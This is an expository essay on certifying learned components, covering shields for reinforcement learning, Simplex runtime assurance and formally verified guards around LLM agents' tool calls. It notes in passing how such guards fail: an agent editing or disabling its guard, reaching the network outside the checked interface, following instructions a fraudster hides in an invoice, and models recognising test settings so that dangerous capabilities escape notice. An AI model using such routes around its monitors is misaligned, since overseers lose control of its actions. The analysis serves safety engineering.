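# Can black-box components be certified by bounding their outputs alone?

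## What certifying a black-box component means

Certification is a formal judgment that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Airliners and nuclear reactor protection systems go through it before they enter service. The judgment rests on documented evidence, as John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, explained in the talk *Can Certification Be Made More Scientific?* (2006). His *Just-in-Time Certification* (2007) divides this documentation into claims, evidence and argument. The claims identify the harms at issue and how much risk of each is tolerable. The evidence comes from analyses, reviews and tests, and the argument links it to the claims.

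A developer who sets all of this out has written a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that "a system is safe for a given application in a given environment". So a safety case for a train on one railway does not automatically cover the same train on another. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to advanced AI. Developers would have to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of use stays below some threshold, such as 0.1%.

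Learned models fit badly into this practice. Engineers who certify conventional software rely on understanding why it works, and use tests to support that understanding. Nobody writes the rules that a learned model follows. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs on a set of examples are good enough. An engineer can read every weight and still not know why the model produced a particular output. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, judged the understanding that certification normally requires to be infeasible for most such components. The people who must vouch for a system containing a learned model therefore need to know whether they can do so by bounding the model's outputs, without understanding how it produces them.

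### The component, the system and the guard

The component is the learned model. The system is the model plus everything between it and the world: the sensors, the software that turns outputs into actions, and any people who approve those actions.

A component is a black box when people observe it only through its inputs and outputs. The term describes the evidence they use, so a model with publicly downloadable weights is still a black box if the argument for its safety doesn't use those weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts the access an outside auditor might have into levels. Black-box access lets the auditor choose inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output) and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access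 is in between. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The energy its heater uses depends on the water level in a way nobody knows in advance. A learned controller opens and closes the inlet valve and finds out by trial and error which levels use less energy. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear on the valve.

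The problem also arises when an AI agent pays a company's invoices. The agent is a language model connected to software tools. It reads each invoice, matches it to an order and instructs the bank to transfer the money. If a transfer is mistaken, the company may never get the money back. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) list irreversible financial actions among the failures that motivate their work on such agents.

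A guard is a separate mechanism that checks each output before it takes effect and can block or replace it. The tank's guard sits between the controller and the valve. Alshiekh and colleagues use a shield, which is a guard that an algorithm computes from a formal requirement and a model of the environment. Their shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve stays open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could enter and none leave, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank. This calculation doesn't depend on how the controller picks its commands.

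Engineers often specify a guard, or any other part, by a contract, which states what will be true of the part's inputs and what will then be true of its outputs. The contract for the tank's guard might say that if the level reading is accurate and the inflow never exceeds 2 litres a second, then no command that reaches the valve can cause an overflow. Contracts let engineers reason from parts to a whole. In an example from Rushby's 2007 lecture slides, program A guarantees P if its environment ensures Q, program B guarantees Q if its environment ensures P, and the two running together guarantee both. Rushby cautioned in *Just-in-Time Certification* that this reasoning, when used for certification, presumes that a failure in one program cannot corrupt the other, for instance by overwriting its memory. Even a guard with a good contract therefore provides very little assurance if the model can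 edit it or switch it off.

A guarantee's trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For the tank, this includes the level sensor, the valve, the guard's program and the figure of 2 litres a second, but not the learned controller. Moon and Varshney publish such a list for their verified agent software. It contains the policy the software enforces, the correspondence between events in the proof and effects in the real world, the assumption that the agent has no other route to the outside, and the tools that check and compile the proof. It does not include the AI model, its prompts or its training.

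### Sampling, enforcing and inspecting

Evidence about a learned model, or about a system that contains one, can come from tests, from a guard or from the model's internals.

Sampling means running the model on a selection of inputs and counting the failures, usually before deployment. Engineers might simulate 10,000 hours of the tank's operation and record every overflow. An auditor might feed 3,000 old invoices to the payment agent and compare its transfers with the correct ones.

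Enforcing happens while the system runs and applies to every output. The tank's guard blocks every command to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A guard on the invoice agent might reject any transfer that exceeds 5,000 euros or goes to an account outside the company's register of suppliers. Some of the certification work therefore also moves to runtime, as Rushby (2008) proposed in *Runtime Certification* for software that changes after its designers have finished with it.

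Inspecting a model requires white-box access to its internals. If the tank's controller is a small neural network, a solver can use its weights to try to prove that no reading above 93 litres ever produces the command to open. Researchers have proved similar properties for an aircraft collision-avoidance network, but Levy and Perl (2026) point out in *Bounding the Black Box* that the computation becomes intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. A language model that pays invoices is vastly larger, so a researcher would have to settle for partial signs, such as activations suggesting that the model represents an invoice as suspicious but pays it anyway. A safety case that uses either kind of evidence no longer treats the model as a black box.

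### Two meanings of a bound on outputs

"Bounding the outputs" can describe sampling or enforcing, and the two produce different guarantees.

Sampling can put an upper limit on how often a component fails. Suppose the invoice agent gets all 3,000 test invoices right, and the tests are a random sample of the invoices it will handle at work. If its true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^3000, which is about 5% when p = 0.1%. The auditor can then claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. For a company with 100,000 invoices a year, that could still mean about a hundred wrong payments, and the bound doesn't limit the size of any of them.

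Levy and Perl want to turn bounds of this type into certificates. A public authority sets a tolerated failure probability, δ, and a domain of input variations, ε, within which the model must behave correctly. A statistical procedure then uses only sampled outputs to compute an upper bound on the model's real failure rate. The model passes only if that bound is no greater than δ, and the certificate covers only inputs within ε.

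A bound from enforcement limits what any single output can do. With the guard in place, no transfer above 5,000 euros leaves the company, whether the model is working well, malfunctioning or following instructions that a fraudster has hidden in an invoice. The limit holds however often the model attempts such a transfer. But a second payment of the same 4,900-euro invoice still goes through, because the amount and the account are both allowed.

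Rushby drew a similar distinction for ordinary software. Some evidence supports statements like "we are 95% confident that this property always holds", while other evidence supports only "we are 95% confident that this property holds with probability 99.9%". Both leave some doubt, but in the first the doubt is about whether someone made a mistake in the proof or overlooked an assumption. The second allows for a rate of failure even if everyone did their work perfectly.

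Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the scenarios they cover. Empirical guarantees cover tested inputs, distributional ones cover inputs from a stipulated probability distribution, and universal ones cover every action the model could issue. They hold that only a formally verified guard provides a universal guarantee. That seems right, but the ranking doesn't consider which requirements each kind of guarantee can express. Their universal guarantee excludes truthfulness and deception, because checking an action's type and arguments cannot determine what its words mean. A tester can at least sample an agent's statements and see how many are false. An enforced bound is therefore stronger than testing, but only for requirements that can be checked from an action's type and arguments.

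Sampling has its own trusted base. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a sound statistical test requires a test environment that reproduces the real one, an accurate picture of the inputs that will occur in use, a reliable way to tell success from failure, and a future that resembles the past. With current AI models, the resemblance between test and use is in doubt. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, found that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice. Very rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that a system that has run for n hours without a failure has about an even chance of running another n hours without one, given no other information. Engineers would have to run a system for around 115,000 years to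 support the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours by tests alone.

The case for inspecting a model's internals starts from the same weakness. Casper and colleagues observe that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. Tests can show that a failure exists, but understanding the model's internal computation could provide evidence that a type of failure is absent. They acknowledge that nobody has yet scaled such thorough analysis to large models.

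### Certifying the component and certifying the system

Certifiers have traditionally certified whole systems. Rushby wrote in 2007 that the US Federal Aviation Administration certified only airplanes, engines and propellers, and had no provision for certifying an operating system apart from the particular airplane that used it. The usual justification is that safety is a property of the whole system. Rushby's example is the thrust reverser, whose doors redirect a jet engine's exhaust to slow the aircraft after landing. The engine must stay at idle thrust while the doors are unlatched, or it may blow them off. An engineer who looked only at the data passing between the engine and reverser controllers would not discover that requirement.

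Even so, Rushby wanted certification to rely more on components. Manufacturers buy in so many parts that neither they nor the certifiers can see inside all of them. This was a problem before learned models made it harder, and the 2007 lecture slides had already concluded that certifiers must work "without looking inside subsystems".

The question about black boxes is two questions. The first is whether an authority can certify the component itself, so that the certificate accompanies the model wherever someone installs it. Levy and Perl's procedure attempts this, although their certificate applies only within the input domain it names. The second is whether an authority can certify a system that contains the model when the safety case doesn't rely on the model at all. Such a safety case assumes that the model may produce any output at any moment and shows that the system stays safe regardless.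 In Moon and Varshney's proof, the AI is literally a procedure with no content, which may return any action that the software's interface can represent.

A component and the system containing it can merit different verdicts. A valve controller that issues random commands deserves no certificate, yet a correct guard will still keep the tank from overflowing. The system will waste energy, because the guard only secures safety and the owner depends on the controller for everything else. Conversely, an invoice model with an excellent test record may sit in a system where anyone who sends the right email can change the supplier register. Some units of assessment fall between the component and the whole system. Clymer and colleagues treat an agent and the classifier that monitors its outputs as a single subsystem, whose risk is assessed separately, and ASEMS expects the separate safety cases of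 sub-systems to be reconciled with the case for the whole.

### Who holds which position

For requirements that a guard can enforce, Alshiekh and colleagues base a machine's safety guarantee on the guard alone, and Moon and Varshney do the same for AI agents. Levy and Perl would certify the model itself from statistical tests of its outputs. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit has to examine the model's internals and how its developer built it. Bloomfield and Rushby rely mostly on guards but accept that some guards need learned components of their own, so real systems fall on a spectrum between guarding a component and trusting it.

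## The case for trusting only the guard: machines and controllers

Engineers who put guards on machines start from the idea that checking an action can be easier than choosing it. Getting fifteen aircraft quickly through the same airspace may take a neural network that nobody can analyse, while checking a proposed flight plan for collisions takes a model of how aircraft move and a lot of arithmetic. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest more generally that "possibly simple means" may be enough to enforce the safety requirements, even where the inner working of a learning algorithm is complex.

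If they are right, certification gets easier in ways described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial for control engineers. A more complex controller doesn't make the guard harder to verify, and engineers don't have to verify the guard again whenever they retrain or replace the controller. The same guard would work with a human pilot in the controller's place. But Hobbs and colleagues don't claim that a guard removes all need for confidence in the controller. They also advise against using a guard where a simple, verifiable controller could do the job, because every guard adds parts that can fail or be attacked.

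The alternative is to verify the learned controller itself. According to *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025), most methods for doing so either cannot handle networks of realistic size or cannot check requirements that must hold indefinitely. All of them also need the network's parameters, which an outside supplier may not hand over, whereas a guard needs only the controller's commands.

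But a guard on a machine has to act early. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. No command can save the car once it reaches the edge, so the guard must slow it long before then. Most of the technical work goes into calculating how early the guard must act.

### How to compute a shield

The engineers first write the requirement in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of moments. G means "at every moment" and X means "at the next moment". For the hot-water tank, G(level < 100) rules out an overflow. To limit valve wear, a closed valve that opens must stay open for two more seconds, which is written G((close and X open) → XX open and XXX open). An algorithm translates these formulas into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. Each second the automaton reads what has happened and what the controller did, and it enters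 an error state as soon as a requirement is violated. The tank's automaton mostly keeps track of how long the valve has been in its present position. This method works only for safety properties, which are requirements that, if violated, are always violated at some definite point in a single run.

The next part is the abstraction, a finite description of how the environment can respond to each action. It may be crude, but it must be conservative, meaning that it allows everything the real environment can do. The tank's abstraction contains the known limits on inflow and outflow. It leaves out the heater and its energy use, which don't affect whether the tank overflows. It also leaves out how likely each flow is.

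The algorithm then combines the automaton and the abstraction into a two-player game. In each turn, the environment picks an observation and the controller picks an action. The controller loses if play reaches the error state. It wins if the environment makes a move that the abstraction excludes, since the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction.

Solving the game means finding the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. The standard method works backwards, starting with every state except the error state. It deletes each state from which the environment can force play out of the set in one turn, whichever action the controller picks. Deleting these states can make others meet the same condition, so the algorithm repeats the step until no more states need deleting.

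The finished shield is little more than a lookup table. In any state, it permits an action only if every possible next state lies in the winning region. Each state in the region has at least one such action, so the controller always has one available.

### The water tank worked through

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) restates the tank with levels in whole litres, which makes the game small enough to solve by hand. A state consists of the level, the valve's position, and how many more seconds the valve must stay in that position (0, 1 or 2). The tank is dry at 0 litres and full at 100. With 99 levels in between, two valve positions and three holding times, there are 594 states in which nothing has gone wrong.

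In nine of these states, it may already be too late to keep the tank from overflowing or running dry. If the valve must stay open for two more seconds, 4 litres could flow in and none out, so the tank may overflow from any level of 96 litres or more. If it must stay open for one more second, 98 and 99 litres are too high. If the valve must stay closed for two more seconds, the tank could lose 2 litres, so 1 and 2 litres are too low. If it must stay closed for one more second, only 1 litre is too low. The other 585 states form the winning region.

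| Valve | Seconds it must still hold | Levels in the winning region (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 2 | 1 to 95 |
| Open | 1 | 1 to 97 |
| Open | 0 | 1 to 99 |
| Closed | 2 | 3 to 99 |
| Closed | 1 | 2 to 99 |
| Closed | 0 | 1 to 99 |

The first row allows at most 95 litres, and the tank may hold 2 litres more after one second, so the limit for opening the valve is the familiar 93 litres.

Now suppose the valve is open and free to move, the tank holds 3 litres, and the learned controller issues a command to close the valve, perhaps because it has found that low levels save energy. After one second the tank might hold only 2 litres with two seconds of closure left, and the fourth row requires at least 3, so the shield blocks the command. Without the block, the level could have fallen to 2, 1 and then 0 with no way to add water. It might also have stayed at 3 if nobody drew any hot water,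 but the abstraction doesn't exclude the bad case. At 4 litres the shield allows the same command, because the tank would still hold at least 1 litre when the valve is free to open again.

The shield can also leave the controller only one option. When the tank holds 98 litres and the valve is open and free to move, keeping it open for one more second could fill the tank, so the shield permits only closing the valve.

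For the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues solve a game with 602 states, only a few of which are losing. Their program computed the shield in less than a second. They also show the shield blocking a command to close the valve.

### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A shield can act before or after the controller chooses an action. In what Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding, the shield gives the controller a list of safe actions and the controller picks one. In post-posed shielding, the controller picks any action, and the shield replaces it with a safe one only if it is unsafe. The controller can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one, which preserves more of the controller's preferences.

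Correction suits a bought-in black box better because it works with a controller that has finished training and doesn't need any information about the shield. But a controller that trains behind a correcting shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions. If it receives the reward for whatever action the shield substituted, its training doesn't discourage unsafe proposals. Even if its designers penalise those proposals, the final controller may still make them. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training, and any certificate has to cover the controller and shield together.

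Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two simulated robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, the tank, and *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. None of the shielded learners broke its safety requirements, and all performed at least as well as the unshielded ones. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its training. In *Seaquest*, the controller received only the pixels on the screen, while the shield got its depth and oxygen data straight from the simulator. That made the shield's task easier than it would be in the physical world, where a guard must rely on sensors.

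### What the proof covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct. As long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows, no run violates the requirement, and the shield always leaves at least one action available. They assume nothing about how the controller chooses its actions.

They also prove that the shield interferes as little as the abstraction allows. Whenever it blocks an action, there is some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far in which that action would create a real chance of a violation, whatever the controller did afterwards. But the abstraction may allow for much worse conditions than actually occur. If the tank's inflow never really exceeded 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres would be harmless, but the shield would still forbid it.

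An abstraction that is too optimistic does more damage. If a burst of pressure pushes 3 litres a second through the valve, opening it at 93 litres floods the boiler room. The theorem remains true, because the game counts a flow that the abstraction rules out as a win for the controller. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs a model of the environment. They argue that this is unavoidable, because when an action's safety depends on the state of the world, nobody can know which actions to forbid without some description of that world.

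### Simplex: a second controller in reserve

The tank has a few hundred states, but an aircraft's position, speed and attitude vary continuously, and a table of all the combinations soon becomes too large to compute. An older design, the Simplex architecture of Lui Sha and colleagues, avoids the table by keeping a backup controller ready. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which the main controller is unverified, but the backup and the decision module that switches between them are verified. The module switches to the backup when the main controller issues a command from which the backup might not be able to recover.

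Their example is a ground rover whose backup controller only brakes. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs v²/(2a) to stop, and it is recoverable as long as that distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. A rover that moves at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. Suppose it is 2.9 metres from a rock and the main controller orders it to hold its speed for another half second. That would leave it 1.9 metres from the rock, too close to stop in time, so the decision module applies the brakes now.

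Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between states that are allowed and states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, so its state is allowed, but it isn't safe because no controller can prevent the crash. A shield's winning region corresponds to the largest set of states from which some controller could keep the machine within allowed states. A Simplex design normally secures a smaller set, made up of the states from which its own backup controller can recover. The rover could perhaps have swerved around the rock, but its backup can't steer, so the decision module intervenes earlier than necessary.

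In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. Phan and colleagues let the decision module return control when a simulation predicts that the main controller won't trigger another switch for a set number of steps. They also retrain the main controller, a neural network, while the backup is in control. The retraining is meant to improve performance, and safety doesn't depend on its success.

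Safety does depend on the backup, so someone has to prove that it can recover from every state in the region assigned to it. If the machine's dynamics and limits are linear, engineers can derive a backup controller and a switching rule with a standard calculation. There is no direct method for nonlinear machines, according to Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (cyber-physical systems, or machines under software control). They see this as the obstacle to wider use of Simplex, and their design removes it.

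### Black-Box Simplex: checking a plan instead of proving a controller

In Black-Box Simplex, neither controller needs a proof. At each step, the main controller proposes one command, and the backup controller extends it into a plan by adding commands meant to bring the machine somewhere safe. The decision module uses a model of the machine to predict what the whole plan would do. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan from the previous step; otherwise the module keeps the old one. The machine then executes the first command of the stored plan, and the rest is kept for the next step.

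A plan passes only if it is permanently safe, meaning that the machine stays within its limits under every disturbance in the model while it carries out the commands and then repeats the last one forever. For a car, such a plan might be to pull over and stop. Aircraft that cannot stop might fly in circles that don't intersect.

The safety theorem follows by induction on the steps. The machine starts with a permanently safe plan in storage. Suppose that at some step the stored plan is permanently safe from the machine's current state. The decision module either keeps that plan or replaces it with another that has passed the same test, so the machine follows a permanently safe plan in either case. After the machine executes the first command, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state because the whole plan was permanently safe from the old one. The stored plan is therefore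 permanently safe at every step, and the machine never leaves its limits.

This argument does not depend on the quality of either controller. If both produce nonsense, every new plan fails the check and the machine follows its last good one. If the check takes too long, the decision module can abandon it and use that stored plan. The argument still requires trusting the decision module, the model of the machine, the assumed limits on disturbances, and the starting plan. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the controllers on separate hardware, so that a fault in either cannot crash the computer that does the checking.

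A decision module that rejected every plan would satisfy the safety theorem but make the machine useless. A second theorem shows that the main controller's commands always go through if that controller only issues commands from which recovery is possible, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. In practice, a weak backup controller reduces performance, because the decision module has to overrule good commands that the backup failed to extend into a safe plan.

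Black-Box Simplex suits machines that have somewhere to stop or a pattern they can repeat indefinitely. The water tank has neither, so it has no permanently safe plan in this sense. A plan that ends with the valve closed may run the tank dry, and one that ends with the valve open may flood it. Alternating between the two on a fixed schedule doesn't help, because the level may still drift up or down. A shield can handle the tank because it reads the level every second and reacts to it.

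### Robots and F-16s in simulation

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two simulations, both using controllers known to be unreliable. In the first, robots start at rest around a circle with a radius of 10 units, and each has to reach the opposite side. Two robots count as colliding if they come within 1.7 units of each other. Both controllers optimise the movements of all the robots over the next ten time steps of 0.3 seconds. The main controller steers the robots to their targets, while the backup sends them out of the circle. The researchers cut the optimisation short to make both controllers unsafe. The decision module accepts a plan only if the robots stay far enough apart throughout and end up on headings that never cross.

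With seven robots, the backup controller produced a plan at step 11 in which the paths of two robots crossed. The decision module rejected it, and all seven robots moved apart by following the stored plan. With twelve robots, the module rejected ten plans, but all the robots still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units. The researchers then extended the check to allow for errors in the measured positions and speeds, or for disturbances at each step. The check took about 2 milliseconds or less on a laptop.

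The second simulation used F-16 aircraft, each described by 16 variables. The aircraft started on a circle and flew towards its centre at 807 feet a second, and the main controller flew each one straight across. The backup consisted of neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers had mostly analysed encounters between two aircraft, so Mehmood and colleagues extended it to larger groups by having each aircraft run it against every other and follow the advice about the closest. The safety requirement was a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the distance that counts as a near mid-air collision.

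| Aircraft | Diameter of the circle | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | 90,000 ft | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

In the run with four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the guarded one was more efficient. The networks alone sent the aircraft on wide detours, while Black-Box Simplex changed their straight paths only as much as needed to keep them 1,500 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the group flew in something like a roundabout, though nobody had programmed that pattern.

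These results are good evidence that combining two unsafe controllers can produce safe behaviour, but weaker evidence about real aircraft. The decision module made its predictions with the same kind of model that stood in for the aircraft, so the simulation could hardly reveal an error in the model. The predictions may also take too long to compute. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. Simulating fifteen in turn, it would run less than four times faster than real time, so it could check only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. A plan that gets fifteen aircraft clear of each other probably takes longer than that. With too little computing power, the aircraft would stay safe, but they would keep falling back on old plans and might never get across.

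### Accepting some risk

A shield that must exclude every violation may end up forbidding every action. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a factory where a service robot inspects machines along narrow corridors while transport robots do their own work. If the transport robots might do anything, there may be no corridor the service robot can safely enter.

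Probabilistic shields calculate risk instead of assuming the worst case. The designers supply a model of how likely each transporter is to take each route. For each action available to the service robot, the shield computes the probability of a collision within a limited number of steps, assuming the robot behaves as safely as possible afterwards. It blocks any action whose risk exceeds that of the safest action by more than a set threshold. Earlier versions computed these probabilities in advance for every combination of state and action, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Könighofer and colleagues compute them during operation, while the robot is travelling to the next junction. They tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*.

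The guarantee weakens in several ways. Because the threshold is relative, the shield always permits the safest action, even if that action carries a 20% risk of a collision. The calculation also stops at a horizon, so it can miss a trap that lies further ahead. Small risks also accumulate. If each decision carried an independent risk of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one collision in a thousand decisions would be about 63%. The trusted base now also includes the designers' estimates of how the transporters behave. The result is a limit on the rate of failure, like the limits obtained from testing, but it is derived from a model and is only as good as the model's probabilities.

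### When the shield's model is itself learned

All these methods need someone to describe the environment. Waga and colleagues tried to learn the description instead. Their shield starts with no knowledge of the environment. While the controller trains, an algorithm collects sequences of actions and outcomes and builds an automaton from them, treating situations as the same if they have led to similar results. From time to time, the program computes a new shield from the latest automaton. The shield can then block an action the controller has never tried if it resembles one that ended badly.

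Waga and colleagues treat untried actions as safe, because the controller could never explore if the shield blocked everything it had no data on. This reverses the rule that an abstraction must be conservative. They prove that the controller cannot violate the requirement if the learned automaton is a true abstraction of the environment, but during training it usually isn't one yet. In that case, the proof guarantees safety only in the limit, and only if the controller eventually tries all the actions the shield allows and its training episodes are long enough to reach every state.

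Waga and colleagues trained controllers on seven simulated tasks, thirty times for each method. The shield made violations during training rarer but did not stop them. In a car-racing task, the number of training episodes in which the car spun off the road fell by about 77% compared with ordinary training. In a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, the average number of bad episodes fell only from about 6,996 to 5,623. The best controllers trained with the shield on that task got through 73% of their test episodes without a violation, against 80% after ordinary training. The researchers suggest that the shield also blocked some useful exploration. Their method looks worthwhile for reducing damage while a robot learns in a laboratory, but a safety case could not rest on it, because the shield's reliability depends on the same kind of trial and error as the controller's.

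### Guards since 2025

Recent work has made guards faster and more adaptable, but it still assumes a sound model of the machine. Corsi and colleagues deal with requirements that change during operation. Their robot drives through unknown terrain, and each obstacle it discovers adds a new requirement. Preparing a shield in advance for every combination of obstacles is impractical, since twenty possible obstacles already give more than a million combinations. Computing a new shield while the robot is driving may take too long.

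They compute one shield for each obstacle in advance and combine the relevant ones as the robot drives, allowing only the actions that all of them permit. Near two obstacles, each shield may permit some actions but none that the other also permits, so the program also removes every state that could lead to such a conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft design in which separate guards for the ground and for no-fly zones can conflict in the same way. The design deals with the most urgent threat first, and may enter a no-fly zone to avoid the ground.

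Corsi and colleagues make worst-case assumptions about terrain their robot hasn't seen yet. The current shield keeps the robot within the area it can observe until a new shield covering its present position is available. The robot never hit an obstacle in the experiments. Updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing a new one. All the obstacles were stationary, and the designers supplied the model of how the robot moves.

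Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, reduce the computation needed for checking in a different setting. Many researchers now train a second neural network alongside a controller to serve as a safety certificate. It assigns a number to every state, positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and the number must never drop below zero as the system moves. If these conditions hold everywhere, the system will always be safe, but checking them everywhere takes a lot of computation. With 100 grid points for each of six variables, a simple check would cover a trillion points, while 100 points would be enough to check a single path through the same space.

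Their monitor therefore checks the certificate only in the region the system could reach in the near future, and it doesn't need access to the controller. If each check finishes before the next observation arrives, a positive result guarantees that the certificate holds for a fixed time ahead. Because the guarantee is limited to that time, the monitor, like Simplex, needs a reliable fallback, and this one must be able to make the system safe before the time runs out, for instance by stopping a vehicle.

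Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, apply the approach to vehicles and drones that use large language and vision models. They put a Simplex layer around the whole system to separate capability from authority. The learned controller may propose anything, but its power to act depends on a monitor and a verified safe controller. They think complete verification of such a large model before it enters a safety-critical system is technically remote, and that for many open-ended tasks people could hardly specify what to verify.

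Zheng and colleagues do not, however, want to leave the model a pure black box. The monitor needs to know where the pedestrians are, and in these systems that information comes from learned perception. They ask designers to make the perception component output an explicit description of the scene, including its uncertainties, that other software can check. They warn that if this description omits a pedestrian, everything that relies on it may be formally correct but wrong about the actual scene. Some of the monitor's thresholds, such as how much uncertainty should trigger the safe controller, will have to come from tests, and they stress that a threshold calibrated on tests is not a formal guarantee.

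## The case for trusting only the guard: AI agents that use software tools

A language-model agent acts on the world through tool calls. A tool call is a structured message that names a function, such as "pay", and supplies its arguments, such as an invoice number, an amount and an account. Ordinary software receives the message and runs the function. A guard can check each call before the function runs, just as the water tank's shield checks each command before it reaches the valve.

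Agents are in one respect easier to guard than machines, because doing nothing is usually safe. If a guard refuses a bank transfer, the money stays where it is, whereas the guard on a moving car has to act early. Guards for agents therefore rarely need a backup controller, but they do need a complete list of the ways the agent can act and accurate records of what has happened so far.

The principles are older than language models. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system for turning written policies into checks on tool calls, lists three of them: check every access, keep the protection mechanism small enough to verify, and give each component the least privilege it needs.

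### A proof that covers every possible model

Moon and Varshney's method, containment verification, applies these principles to the agentic framework, the program that receives a model's output and carries out the actions in it. The framework is ordinary code, so a proof checker can handle it.

The framework accepts only values of a fixed type, Action, which lists the kinds of action available and the arguments each takes. For the invoice agent, the actions might include reading an invoice, asking for approval and making a payment. In the proof, the empty procedure that stands for the model may return any value of this type, a technique verification engineers call havoc. It might return a payment of a million euros to a stranger, so the proof must show that the framework handles that case.

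The framework produces a boundary event for each action, which represents the action's effect on the outside world. If the framework makes a payment, the event is that payment. If it rejects the action, the event is "no effect". The proof therefore constrains what the framework does, not just what it logs.

At each step, the framework in state s receives action a, emits event e and moves to state s′. A policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that every step must satisfy. The invoice agent's policy might allow any step in which e is "no effect" or a payment of at most 5,000 euros to a registered supplier.

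A real framework contains a lot of bookkeeping that has nothing to do with the policy, so Moon and Varshney use two descriptions of it. The abstract machine M contains little more than the policy requires, while the machine I models the framework's actual operation. They then prove that I refines M. This means finding a way to pair the states and events of the two machines so that three conditions hold:

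1. The starting states of M and I form a pair.
2. If two states form a pair and I can take a step on some action, then M can take a step on the same action that emits a paired event and ends in a paired state.
3. In any such pair of steps, if M's step satisfies its policy Π_M, then I's step satisfies its policy Π_I.

Suppose every run of M satisfies Π_M, whatever sequence of actions it receives, and I refines M. Then, by the soundness theorem, Π_I(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds at every step i of every run of I, whichever model supplies the actions.

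For any run of I, the first condition pairs its starting state with M's. The second supplies a matching step of M for each action in turn, which builds a complete run of M on the same sequence of actions. Every step of that run satisfies Π_M by assumption, so by the third condition every step of the original run satisfies Π_I. The proof covers every sequence of actions, so it holds regardless of how the model chooses them or how capable the model is.

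### From the proof to running software

Moon and Varshney did this for PocketFlow, a very small open-source framework whose interface has four kinds of action in their version. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language that has a built-in proof checker and can translate verified code into Python. Their policy lets the agent read files only inside one folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps. Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. When they gave the resulting Python program a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only the permitted ones.

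The theorem concerns events in a model of the framework. To extend it to the real world, Moon and Varshney assume effect exclusivity, which means that everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the typed interface and appears in the model as an event. The assumption fails if the agent can reach the network or the file system directly, or if an operating system fault opens another route. They therefore recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which restricts what a process can access but usually has no formal proof of its own.

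*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves a similar theorem by induction over an agent's actions. Its proof likewise assumes that the monitor observes every action and that actions have no side effects beyond those in the formal model. A certifier who accepts either proof still has to inspect the installation for other ways the agent could affect the outside world.

The guarantee also depends on how narrow the interface is. A policy can check the amount and account of a payment, but a general command line accepts any program as its argument. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that exposing a general command line reduces the guarantee to whatever someone can prove about it.

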